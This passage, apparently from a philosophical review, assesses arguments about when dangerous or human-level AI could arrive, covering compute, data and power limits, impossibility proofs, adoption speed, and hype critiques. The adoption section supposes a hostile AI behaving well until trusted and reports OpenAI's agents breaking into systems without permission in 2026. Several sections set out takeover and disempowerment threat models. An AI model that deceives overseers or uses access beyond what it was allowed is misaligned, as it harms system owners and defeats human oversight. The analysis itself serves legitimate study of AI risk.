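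On this estimate, AI already speeds up research considerably, but not enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and think the return has recently been rising. They had no data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. Chan and colleagues also think the threshold hasn't been reached but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

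If AI does cross the threshold, the acceleration could be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI becomes much better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. They think it plausible that AI would also become much better at other tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics and much of coding. Like recent progress on such tasks, this would do more to bring about PAI than AGI.

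### Which arguments does the criticism damage?

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence and criticizes the idea that it will grow far beyond that level, so the criticism doesn't target the arrival premise. Dung says that his argument doesn't depend on the singularity hypothesis. A reader could therefore accept all five of Thorstad's reasons and still expect AGI by 2100.

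The criticism from diminishing returns most weakens the argument Thorstad attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which a single AI project improves so quickly, perhaps within days or months, that its system gains control of the world before anyone can catch up. Without an intelligence explosion, rival projects and governments have time to respond. The criticism also weakens the second half of Chalmers's argument, that superintelligence will follow within decades of AI that surpasses humans. It does not affect his first premise, that human-level AI will arrive within centuries.

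Carlsmith's argument doesn't assume an explosion either. Thorstad commends attempts to argue without that assumption, but adds that anyone making them has more to prove. Carlsmith describes AI that gains power through hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons, but Thorstad thinks Carlsmith says too little about how this would lead to existential catastrophe. Thorstad points out that even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of causing one.

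This difficulty affects Carlsmith's fifth premise rather than his 65% estimate for arrival, but in Dung's argument it affects the arrival premise. An intelligence explosion would have made it easy to explain how AI could defeat humanity. Without one, Dung has to rely on the more modest advantages of speed and numbers. A million expert researchers would be formidable, but Dung needs further argument to show that they could overcome human resistance.

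Diminishing returns could threaten the arrival premise more directly by slowing the people trying to build human-level AI. Part of the recent progress came from rapid hiring. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A company with 5,000 employees that grew 2.5-fold a year would need more people than there are on Earth within 16 years. Human effort will therefore have to grow much more slowly, and if ideas keep getting harder to find, software progress will slow too unless AI makes up the difference. AI could do that without causing an explosion, since even a feedback loop below the threshold adds to human effort.

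Diminishing returns are a bigger problem for forecasts about the next few years, because many of them count on AI to help with AI research. Cotra, for instance, relied mainly on this help when she moved her forecast from 2050 to 2040. Someone who expected little help could go back to a date around 2050, which is still twenty years before Carlsmith's deadline.

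## Could progress stop short of dangerous AI?

Diminishing returns might only delay dangerous AI, but progress could also stop before anyone builds it. Cappelen and colleagues call it a technical plateau if the science proves so hard that researchers never work out how to make AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. By this strict standard, progress has not plateaued if AI becomes powerful enough for a terrorist group to destroy humanity with it, even if the AI never acts on its own.

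They raise three challenges to this way of surviving:

1. Once AI is about as intelligent as people, it could help to improve AI, and this might lead to superintelligence.
2. Superintelligence may not be necessary. Millions of human-level AIs in control of much of the economy and many weapons could be enough, a possibility that Bales and colleagues call "supernumerosity".
3. Scaling laws and the new abilities of larger models suggest that human-level AI will come soon.

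The first challenge depends on the disputed growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis. The third shows that progress has not stopped yet, which is weak evidence about barriers that nobody has reached. The second is the strongest, because it lowers the level at which progress would have to stop to prevent dangerous AI. A plateau slightly above human ability would be too high. Human brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible, so a lower plateau would have to come from the limits of engineering.

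The second challenge also covers the worry that superintelligence is incoherent because intelligence is many abilities, not one quantity. Bostrom answers that a mind that had ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster would be superintelligent in a clear enough sense. But a million capable workers, or Dung's PAI, would be dangerous whether or not anyone could rank them on a single scale.

In one sample calculation, Cappelen and colleagues imagine someone who gives a technical plateau a 10% chance and puts the probability of doom at 21.6%. If that person raised the chance of a plateau to 50% and changed nothing else, the probability of doom would fall to 12%. A plateau alone would make the risk negligible only if it were nearly certain.

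### Technical and deliberate halts

A worldwide ban would also stop progress, but it would make Dung's second premise false and leave the first true, since the first is about what people could build if they tried. Unlike a technical plateau, a ban would work only for as long as governments enforced it.

Science needs money, talent and suitable norms, so Cappelen and colleagues allow that a halt caused by lack of funding could count as either technical or cultural. Dung's definition gives a clearer answer. If investors lose interest in a project they could afford, the first premise is still true but the second is false. If the project would cost more than the world economy could supply, the first premise is false. Carlsmith's first premise requires APS systems to be "financially feasible" as well as possible.

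### Is human-level AI impossible?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that it is. Their argument has three main steps:

1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and body interacting with their surroundings.
2. Mathematics cannot model such systems well enough to reproduce their behaviour. They change their own parts and rules as they go, so data about their past do not reliably represent their future.
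3. Computers can run only mathematical models.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no computer will have human-level intelligence. The second step is plausible if "reproduce" means predicting exactly what a particular person will do. But a machine could match a person's abilities without copying the person, as chess programs do. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that the world outside chess is itself a complex system, so a machine would need an exact model of the world instead. Yet people run companies and win wars without such a model, so rough models that somebody keeps correcting are evidently good enough.

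Landgrebe and Smith also argue in the book, which came out a few months before ChatGPT, that machines will not master human language. The arrival premise concerns what machines can do, so what matters here is that they can converse well, even if Landgrebe and Smith could say that good conversation isn't mastery.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would not rule out every dangerous ability. Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines can excel in systems that mathematics describes well, and computer networks largely fit that description. Their argument therefore allows for superhuman hacking, though not for superhuman persuasion or strategy. Superhuman hacking would be enough for PAI, but probably not for the rest of Dung's premise.

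Iris van Rooij and colleagues make a narrower and more precise claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thinking might be a form of computation, but offer a proof that producing human-like thinking by learning from data is computationally intractable. In their set-up, an engineer can sample as many examples as they like of situations and human responses to them. The engineer has to find a program $A$, no longer than a fixed length, that satisfies

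$$P\big(A(s)\in B_s\big)\ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

Here $s$ is a situation drawn from the same distribution $D$ as the examples, $B_s$ is the set of human-like responses to it, $B$ is the set of all possible responses, and $n$ is the size of the situation's description. The fraction is the chance that a random response would be human-like. The program only has to beat this chance by a margin $\epsilon(n)$ that doesn't shrink too quickly as $n$ grows.

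These assumptions favor the engineer, who has perfect data, may use any learning method and has to meet a very low standard. The proof works by reduction, showing that a fast method for this task could also be used to solve a second problem. That problem is to tell whether some short program predicts a set of data perfectly or every such program does little better than guessing. Complexity theorists had already shown that it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A fast learning method would therefore make it possible to solve every problem in NP quickly with the help of random choices, and almost no computer scientist believes that can be done.

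Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The reduction needs a method that works for whatever distribution $D$ the other problem supplies, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour. But an engineer only needs a method that works on the data humans produce. Even if no fast method can learn every distribution, one might still learn this one. Similarly, finding the shortest delivery route is intractable in general, but firms still plan good routes.

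Guerzhoy identifies two obstacles to repairing the proof. The first is defining "human-like" precisely enough to say which distributions count. The second is accounting for a learning system's biases, the kinds of pattern it finds easily, since a system whose biases suit human data could succeed where a general method would fail.

Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive. The theorem's low standard makes it impressive but also creates a problem for it, because language models already give human-like responses far more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues can correctly answer that the theorem is about how difficulty grows with $n$, so success in small cases doesn't refute it. But then we can't use the theorem to tell whether the cases that matter are too large. The theorem also concerns only human-like thinking, and a machine could be dangerous without thinking like a person.

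### Limits on data, power, chips and money

Progress could also stop because developers run out of resources such as power or chips. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimates the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. It finds that power would probably limit training first, followed by chips, and that the four constraints together would allow a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so by these estimates training runs could still grow about 400-fold.

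Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the 3.6-fold growth in the retrospective on Cotra's model. The last column of the table shows when growth at this pace from mid-2025 would reach each limit if the limit stayed at its 2030 level.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Reached at fivefold growth |
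|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one site (1–5 gigawatts) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 20 to 600 | 2027 to 2029 |
| Power across many US sites (2–45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 40 to 4,000 | 2027 to 2030 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 200 to 10,000 | 2028 to 2031 |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 120 to 400,000 | 2028 to 2033 |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 6,000 to 200,000 | 2030 to 2033 |

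The last limit exists because some steps of training have to wait for others, however many chips share the work.

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that people have published the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, after adjusting for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on it. They expected developers to begin using all of it between 2026 and 2032. In *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI considers it plausible that this will happen before 2027.

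A rough calculation shows what that much text allows. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and the Chinchilla results imply about 20 tokens per parameter. With $D$ tokens, the best-sized model has $D/20$ parameters, so

$$C \approx 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3\,D^2$$

For 300 trillion tokens, this gives about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, some 50 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it would reach that level around the start of 2028. Because the compute that can be used grows with the square of the data, ten times as much data would allow a hundred times as much compute. *AI in 2030* suggests that images, video and audio might expand the data supply tenfold or more, but it is unclear whether a model learns as much from them as from text. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a speculative forum post, predicts a more serious shortage,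 in which the largest model of 2028 has less than a quarter of the data it could use.

Developers can also train models on text that other models wrote. Cappelen and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues (2023) for the concern that models will fail to learn from such data. A model that only imitates earlier models copies their mistakes. But developers can have a model attempt many problems and keep only the answers that pass a check, and the check adds information the model didn't have. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 began with tens of millions of tokens of human material and generated trillions more. This method works best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to check, so a shortage of human text would probably slow progress most in work that is hard to check.

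**Power.** In 2024, Epoch AI expected US data centres to have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI data centres worldwide had reached that figure by the end of 2025. Although the second figure is global, the 2024 forecast now looks low. The largest single site has close to one gigawatt, and the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued to the end of 2030, one site would need nearly 30 gigawatts, as much as all the world's AI data centres had at the end of 2025, so the trend will almost certainly slow. But *AI in 2030* puts the need at only about 10 gigawatts, and developers could spread a training run over many sites. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI expects to have more than 10 gigawatts across all its data centres in 2027.

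The supply of chips may become the tighter limit. According to *AI in 2030*, a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power, which was growing 2.3-fold a year. If training runs grow fivefold a year, one run would need a quarter of the world's supply by about 2028 and all of it by about 2030. Even a quarter would be a lot for one company. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% in 2025. Longer training runs would help a little, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a run started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake them.

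The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the largest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing this year, or about 2% of US output. The total computing power of new chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys is growing 1.49-fold, which implies that spending on chips is growing about 1.7-fold a year. If the whole $670 billion grew at that rate, it would pass 10% of today's US output in a little over three years. Investors would need extraordinary returns to fund that much spending.

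Companies may also have to wait longer to see returns as they expand their computing power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that companies will expand in steps and check the returns after each one, rather than risk a thousandfold expansion all at once. Larger steps take longer. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years and a new chip factory four or five. If each tenfold expansion adds a year to the wait, a trillion-dollar cluster expected in 2030 on the current trend would instead arrive in about 2035.

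The evidence of this slowdown is only slight so far. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site now has the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta's Hyperion is due to have 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be a doubling time of almost eleven months, but another company may build a larger site by then.

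### What if scaling slows in the 2030s?

These limits make it likely that training compute will grow much more slowly after about 2030. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects AGI by 2030 and thinks it needs much more scaling, but a much smaller one for a premise that allows until 2100.

Suppose the largest training run reaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, and the share of the economy spent on the largest run never rises after that. If the economy grows by 2% a year, it will be four times as large in 2100. *AI in 2030* cites an analysis that found room for at least a 50-fold improvement in chips. The 2030 estimate already includes about a fourfold improvement, so roughly a twelvefold improvement remains. Together, the larger economy and better chips would allow a run of about 10^31 FLOP, some 20,000 times Grok 4. That is close to Cotra's short-horizon anchor, but the increase over Grok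 4 is only a little more than four orders of magnitude, and Dung projects ten.

Better algorithms would have to supply the other five or six orders of magnitude. At the recent rate of about threefold a year, this would take twelve years. At the 30% a year that Cotra assumed in 2020, it would take about fifty, still before 2080. Algorithmic progress might slow too, since researchers need computing power for experiments. But the calculation rests on a deliberately pessimistic assumption about hardware, that no new kind of chip will appear in seventy years.

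A slowdown should still change people's forecasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of AGI arriving is 5% a year from 2027 to 2032, while compute grows quickly, and 1% a year afterwards. The chance of arrival is then 26% by 2032, 50% by 2070 and 63% by 2100. The slow decades contribute more than the fast years because there are so many of them. The forecast would stay at 26% if progress stopped completely in 2032, but the limits on inputs are no reason to expect that, because people can work on a shortage of power or chips in the 2030s for the rest of the century.

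### Would slow adoption prevent disempowerment?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't expect progress to stop, but in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will change society slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. They distinguish invention, in which researchers develop new methods, from innovation, in which companies turn those methods into products. Adoption follows when people and firms decide to use the products, and diffusion is the wider process in which organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too, and to come most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

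A survey found that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor were unimpressed because this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power. Supply was growing quickly too. In November, Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. If people want more AI than the chips can provide, a shortage of hardware is holding back adoption, as well as the reluctance and slow reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise.

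Forecasts of AI's economic effects fit their view better. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about AI and the US economy. The economists on average gave a 61% chance of at least moderate progress by 2030, which would include AI able to do almost any five-day freelance programming job. Yet the median forecast in every group, including the AI company employees, was economic growth of 2.5% a year, compared with government and private forecasts of about 2%. Economists who expected little change cited slow adoption among their reasons. Even if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists expected growth of only 3.5%.

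These are forecasts, and economists have never observed an economy with such machines. The evidence on jobs is mixed. Karger and colleagues describe one study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among young US workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Another study they describe found a similar fall in Denmark, but no strong link to whether firms had adopted AI. So far, people have started using AI faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity would suggest, but the economy as a whole has changed about as slowly as the comparison would suggest.

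Whether slow adoption protects humanity depends on how AI would take power. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires wide adoption, since people lose influence only as machines replace them throughout society. So does a world in which millions of AIs run the economy. A takeover that began inside an AI company would need far fewer users. AI companies have adopted their own agents faster than almost anyone else, and one company's computers could run an enormous number of them.

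Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody will put AI in charge of anything important until it has proved reliable at less important work. This is a good answer to stories in which people hand over power carelessly. But a hostile AI might behave well until people trusted it, or break into systems without permission, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Keeping power is harder than breaking in. To survive without people, an AI would need machines that could run power stations, mines and chip factories, and at present people do that work.

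Adoption therefore affects Dung's first premise, even though the premise is about what people can build. The same AI might fail to disempower humanity if people run the infrastructure but succeed if machines do. Slow adoption could also delay the development of such AI, because companies that earn less have less to spend on the next model. But Narayanan and Kapoor predict a delay of decades. If adoption took forty years from 2026, a takeover that depended on it could begin in 2066, four years before Carlsmith's deadline and 34 before Dung's.

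## Is the expectation of near-term AI hype or ideology?

The objections so far concern what machines will be able to do. Many critics ask instead why people expect powerful AI soon, and they blame money, ideology or both. They often make four claims together:

1. Short timelines serve the commercial interests of AI companies.
2. The idea of AGI comes from a family of objectionable ideologies.
3. Calling AGI inevitable makes a choice look like a forecast.
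4. Attention to future AI distracts people from the harm that AI does now.

All four claims could be true and dangerous AI could still arrive by 2070. Such criticism may be relevant to whether the arrival premise is true, to how much we should trust the evidence for it, or only to what we should spend our time discussing.

### Commercial interests

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that AI is "a con" that will make a few companies rich at the expense of other people's work and data. They define hype as exaggerating the importance of something that you supposedly must buy or invest in early or miss out on. They think warnings of catastrophe help the sellers by making the technology sound powerful. When Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI in 2023 by asking for everyone's "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity, the answers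 ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" and say that such estimates come from fantasy.

*On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, a book extract, traces AI hype back to the Cold War, when the founders of AI won military funding with huge claims and little evidence. The money now comes from investors too. In the second quarter of 2024, venture capital firms put $27.1 billion into AI and machine-learning companies, nearly half of everything they invested.

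These incentives are a good reason to discount what companies say, especially since their predictions have a mixed record. But a computer-checked proof is correct or incorrect regardless of who paid for it, and most of the researchers who answer surveys don't run AI companies.

Bender and Hanna also have an argument that bears on the arrival premise. They say that "AI" is a marketing term for several kinds of automation, such as systems that help set bail, match faces, recommend films, translate speech or generate text. Selling them under one name makes each look like a sign of a single growing intelligence. If they are right, better photo-sorting is no evidence that AGI is near. The warning is useful, but Dung's evidence comes from one kind of system, the language model. A single model, GPT-6 Astra, can do very hard mathematics, play unfamiliar games and complete some freelance projects.

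ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, mostly turned people's statements into questions, yet Weizenbaum was alarmed by how readily people treated it as an agent. Their reaction is a reason to distrust the impression of intelligence we get from talking to a machine. This concern matters less for tests in which the machine has to produce something that either works or doesn't.

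### When does the origin of a belief matter?

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake biting its tail. Dreams are a poor way to do chemistry, but benzene does have a ring structure. Similarly, a forecast can be true even if it comes from a salesperson.

The origin of a belief matters when the belief is used as evidence. Suppose you read the time from a clock and then learn that the clock stopped yesterday. You have lost your reason for believing that time, though it could still be right. Similarly, if people would have held a belief whatever the facts were, their holding it is very little evidence that it is true. Philosophers call this a debunking argument.

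A successful debunking argument removes support for a belief without supporting its opposite. Even if commercial pressure had produced every prediction that AI will arrive soon, we would not know that it was far away. We would have to look for other evidence about when it will arrive.

### Does AGI come from a bad family of ideas?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They wanted to save space, because they kept having to explain that one person, such as Bostrom, had ties to nearly all of the movements. In a discussion published as Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres, a former longtermist, says that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism,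 the project of radically enhancing human beings, and describes it as the backbone of the bundle. Longtermism combines the movements' themes into a view of what the distant future should be like.

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI grew out of Anglo-American eugenics. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they conclude that racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say this produces technology that harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, while its builders talk about "safety" to avoid accountability.

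This argument is mainly about why people want to build AGI, and it could be right about that even if they succeed. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the basic equation of rocket flight, was a Russian cosmist who dreamed of humanity spreading through space. His philosophy had no effect on whether rockets would fly. If anything, an ideology that attracts money and talent could bring AGI forward. Gebru says, for example, that Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism.

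According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), some critics go further and argue that these ideologies undermine both the moral and the intellectual legitimacy of AI alignment research. The moral charge is a question of values, but to support the intellectual charge, critics must also show that those values distort people's beliefs about the facts.

Ideology could well distort forecasts of AGI. Someone who hopes that AGI will make them immortal has an obvious motive to expect it within their lifetime. Wishful thinking is a worse explanation of why people expect AGI to kill them, though Bender and Hanna suggest that powerful people enjoy imagining themselves as heroes who save humanity. These guesses are plausible, but to debunk the forecasts, critics would also need evidence that people with such motives give earlier dates than equally informed people without them.

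### Forecasts from people who are already worried

Agreement within a community can be misleading evidence even if all its members are honest and careful. Imagine that 1,000 researchers study the case for expecting dangerous AI soon, and 100 of them find it convincing. Those 100 take jobs in AI safety, while the other 900 go back to what they were doing. A poll of AI safety researchers would then show almost complete agreement, as it would if the case had convinced 600 of the original 1,000.

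We need to know what share of all the people who looked at the case were convinced. Suppose a sound case would convince 60% of them and an unsound one 10%. If we randomly pick one of the 1,000 people who looked at it and that person was convinced, the odds that the case is sound rise sixfold, which would raise a 50% probability to about 86%. If we pick someone who works in AI safety, the odds hardly change, because we would have expected that person to be convinced whether or not the case was sound.

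Arguments are filtered in a similar way. People who are already worried look for most of the new reasons to worry, and people who aren't usually stop thinking about the subject. The number of arguments for short timelines is therefore poor evidence that timelines are short. This doesn't make any particular argument worse, and readers can check each one without knowing who thought of it.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The paper suggests that not knowing the arguments affects these experts' judgement. But the same correlation would appear if people who were already concerned were more likely to read about AI safety.

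The Müller and Bostrom poll is the clearest case of respondent selection affecting a forecast that philosophers rely on. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that about 68% of its respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran. They also observe that Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, rejected the older arguments for a coming singularity and used expert surveys instead. If the survey respondents had already absorbed those arguments, their forecasts reflected the same arguments, now with "an air of scientific credibility".

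This is a fair objection, and Walsh's survey of a broader range of AI experts gives a rough idea of how much it matters. Its median date was about twenty years later. That is a large difference for anyone planning a career or a policy, but the date is still before Carlsmith's deadline.

The larger surveys by Grace and colleagues are less exposed to this problem, but critics have objected to the group that runs them, AI Impacts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that the group has ties to effective altruism. Katja Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. Surveyors could still influence the results through the wording of their questions. But this team published the much later date for occupations as well as the date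 for tasks, so its critics can cite the later one.

### Is AGI a forecast or a choice?

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) sets out in detail the objection to describing AGI as inevitable. It finds that two essays that look forward to AGI present it as the next in a long series of ages. Such stories make the outcome of decisions by particular firms and their investors appear to follow from a historical logic "that no one chose and no one can reasonably oppose", so anyone who objects seems to be resisting progress.

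Some writers do make claims this strong. According to Fisher and Severini, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge asserted in 1983 that a technological singularity was inevitable, but said that the process leading to it was unpredictable and unimportant. Kurzweil has called the singularity our "destiny". In 1909, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

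Sceptics have also made forecasts from curves that turned out to be wrong. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, argues that growth under competition eventually levels off, following an S-shaped curve. In the early 2000s he fitted such a curve to internet use and predicted that it would level off at about 72% of the population. In the United States it is now about 92%. Fisher and Severini conclude that both sides depend on assumptions about history that technical expertise can't settle.

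The arrival premise, however, concerns only what people could build, so it doesn't require dangerous AI to be inevitable. The objection is much stronger against Dung's second premise, that people will build dangerous AI if they can, because governments and companies could decide not to.

Whether a statement about AGI is a forecast also depends on who makes it. When the head of an AI company says that AGI will exist by 2029, the statement is partly a plan. The same statement from a philosopher with no influence over the company is an ordinary prediction about what other people will do, and the philosopher can make it while hoping to be wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for example, expect rapid progress but argue against racing to AGI.

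Fisher and Severini worry that believing AGI is coming could bring it about. If states and companies think it will arrive anyway, each has a reason to get there first, and the resulting race may produce it. A race would bring in more money and researchers, but it would not remove a technical barrier. The worry is a reason to be careful about announcing the belief, and above all about adding that nothing can be done. It does not debunk the belief, because a belief that helps to make itself true is more likely to be accurate.

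### Does talk of future AI distract from present harms?

In June 2023, Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that doomsday talk does damage in two ways. It portrays AI as an all-powerful machine, and this encourages countries to compete for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating companies. It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

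Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn this line of thought into an explicit argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it leads executives who want to regulate themselves to dominate policy debates, it leads companies to steer discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that these effects would distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract from those harms.

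Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives were already influential, and industries such as tobacco have usually played down the dangers of their products. California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they allow that some distraction may occur.

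They argue more convincingly that critics haven't proved the effects than that the effects don't exist. One governor's decisions are a small sample, and nobody knows which bills politicians would have written if they had never heard of existential risk. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development. That affiliation is a reason to check their examples, but rejecting their conclusion because of it would repeat the genetic fallacy.

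Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

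The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of present harms, such as bias and misinformation.

| Rating of present harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not comparable | +0.12 |
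| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 is clearly significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. The fall of 0.42, which the distraction hypothesis predicts, narrowly misses significance and didn't recur in the larger June experiment. Participants in that experiment also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

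So reading about catastrophe doesn't seem to make people stop caring about bias. But the experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, whereas much of the critics' complaint is about legislators' time, research funding and speaking invitations, where the trade-off may be real. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* notes that policymakers at the 2025 Paris summit moved away from existential risk, and welcomes this for now because resources are limited.

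In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replies to *Nature* with a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. Even a 0.1% chance of AI ending humanity would be ten thousand times over that limit. Price sees no reason not to care about both kinds of risk.

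The rule is about when to pay attention to a danger. It gives no reason to think the danger more probable, and it doesn't settle how to divide a fixed budget. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a thief. Bender and Hanna use the case to show that some harms from AI have already happened, so these harms deserve attention regardless of when AGI might arrive.

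The distraction argument also can't be used against the arrival premise, because it depends on whether that premise is true. If dangerous AI were ten years away, preparing for it would hardly be a distraction. To show that preparing is a distraction, a critic must first give an independent reason to think such AI is remote or impossible, such as van Rooij and colleagues' proof.

### Who gains from dismissing short timelines?

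Defenders reply that the idea is older than the industry said to profit from it. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, when there was hardly any AI industry to promote, and Fisher and Severini trace similar ideas to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s. Gebru's own memories support this, since she recalls that more than ten years ago the people who talked about superintelligence were on the fringe and many AI researchers laughed at them.

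This is a better reply to Bender and Hanna than to Gebru and Torres, who also say that the idea began in small intellectual movements before companies took it up. The reply concerns only the general idea, not particular dates. The date Good predicted passed long ago, so the idea's early origin is no evidence that today's predicted dates are right.

Many of the people who warn about AI have little to gain from its sale. Brauner and Chan (2023) point out in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that more than 100 professors of AI signed a public warning in May 2023. Geoffrey Hinton left Google the same month, mainly to be free to criticise the industry. Professors benefit when their field seems important, but much less directly than shareholders. The warning was a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and it gave no date. The signatures are therefore good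 evidence that the concern is more than marketing, but they provide almost no evidence about when dangerous AI will arrive.

Scepticism can also be profitable, since a company that wants to avoid regulation gains if legislators believe that dangerous AI is far away. Nick Clegg, while president of global affairs at Meta, doubted speculative predictions about AI's abilities and said that its current problems deserved our full attention. Academics have incentives too. Fisher and Severini say that universities have long dismissed questions about the distant future of technology, particularly when people from the tech industry ask them. Rejecting beliefs about timelines because the people who hold them have a motive would therefore rule out most beliefs on both sides.

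### Critics and the advances of 2025 and 2026

In their book, finished in late 2024, Bender and Hanna dismissed promises about AI as largely hype, including that it was "on the verge of doing science for us". Their examples included Galactica, a language model from Meta that invented scientific references in 2022. The promise has since come true in mathematics, where AI has found solutions to two of the Millennium Prize problems. They also mentioned cures for cancer and solutions to global warming, which AI has not delivered.

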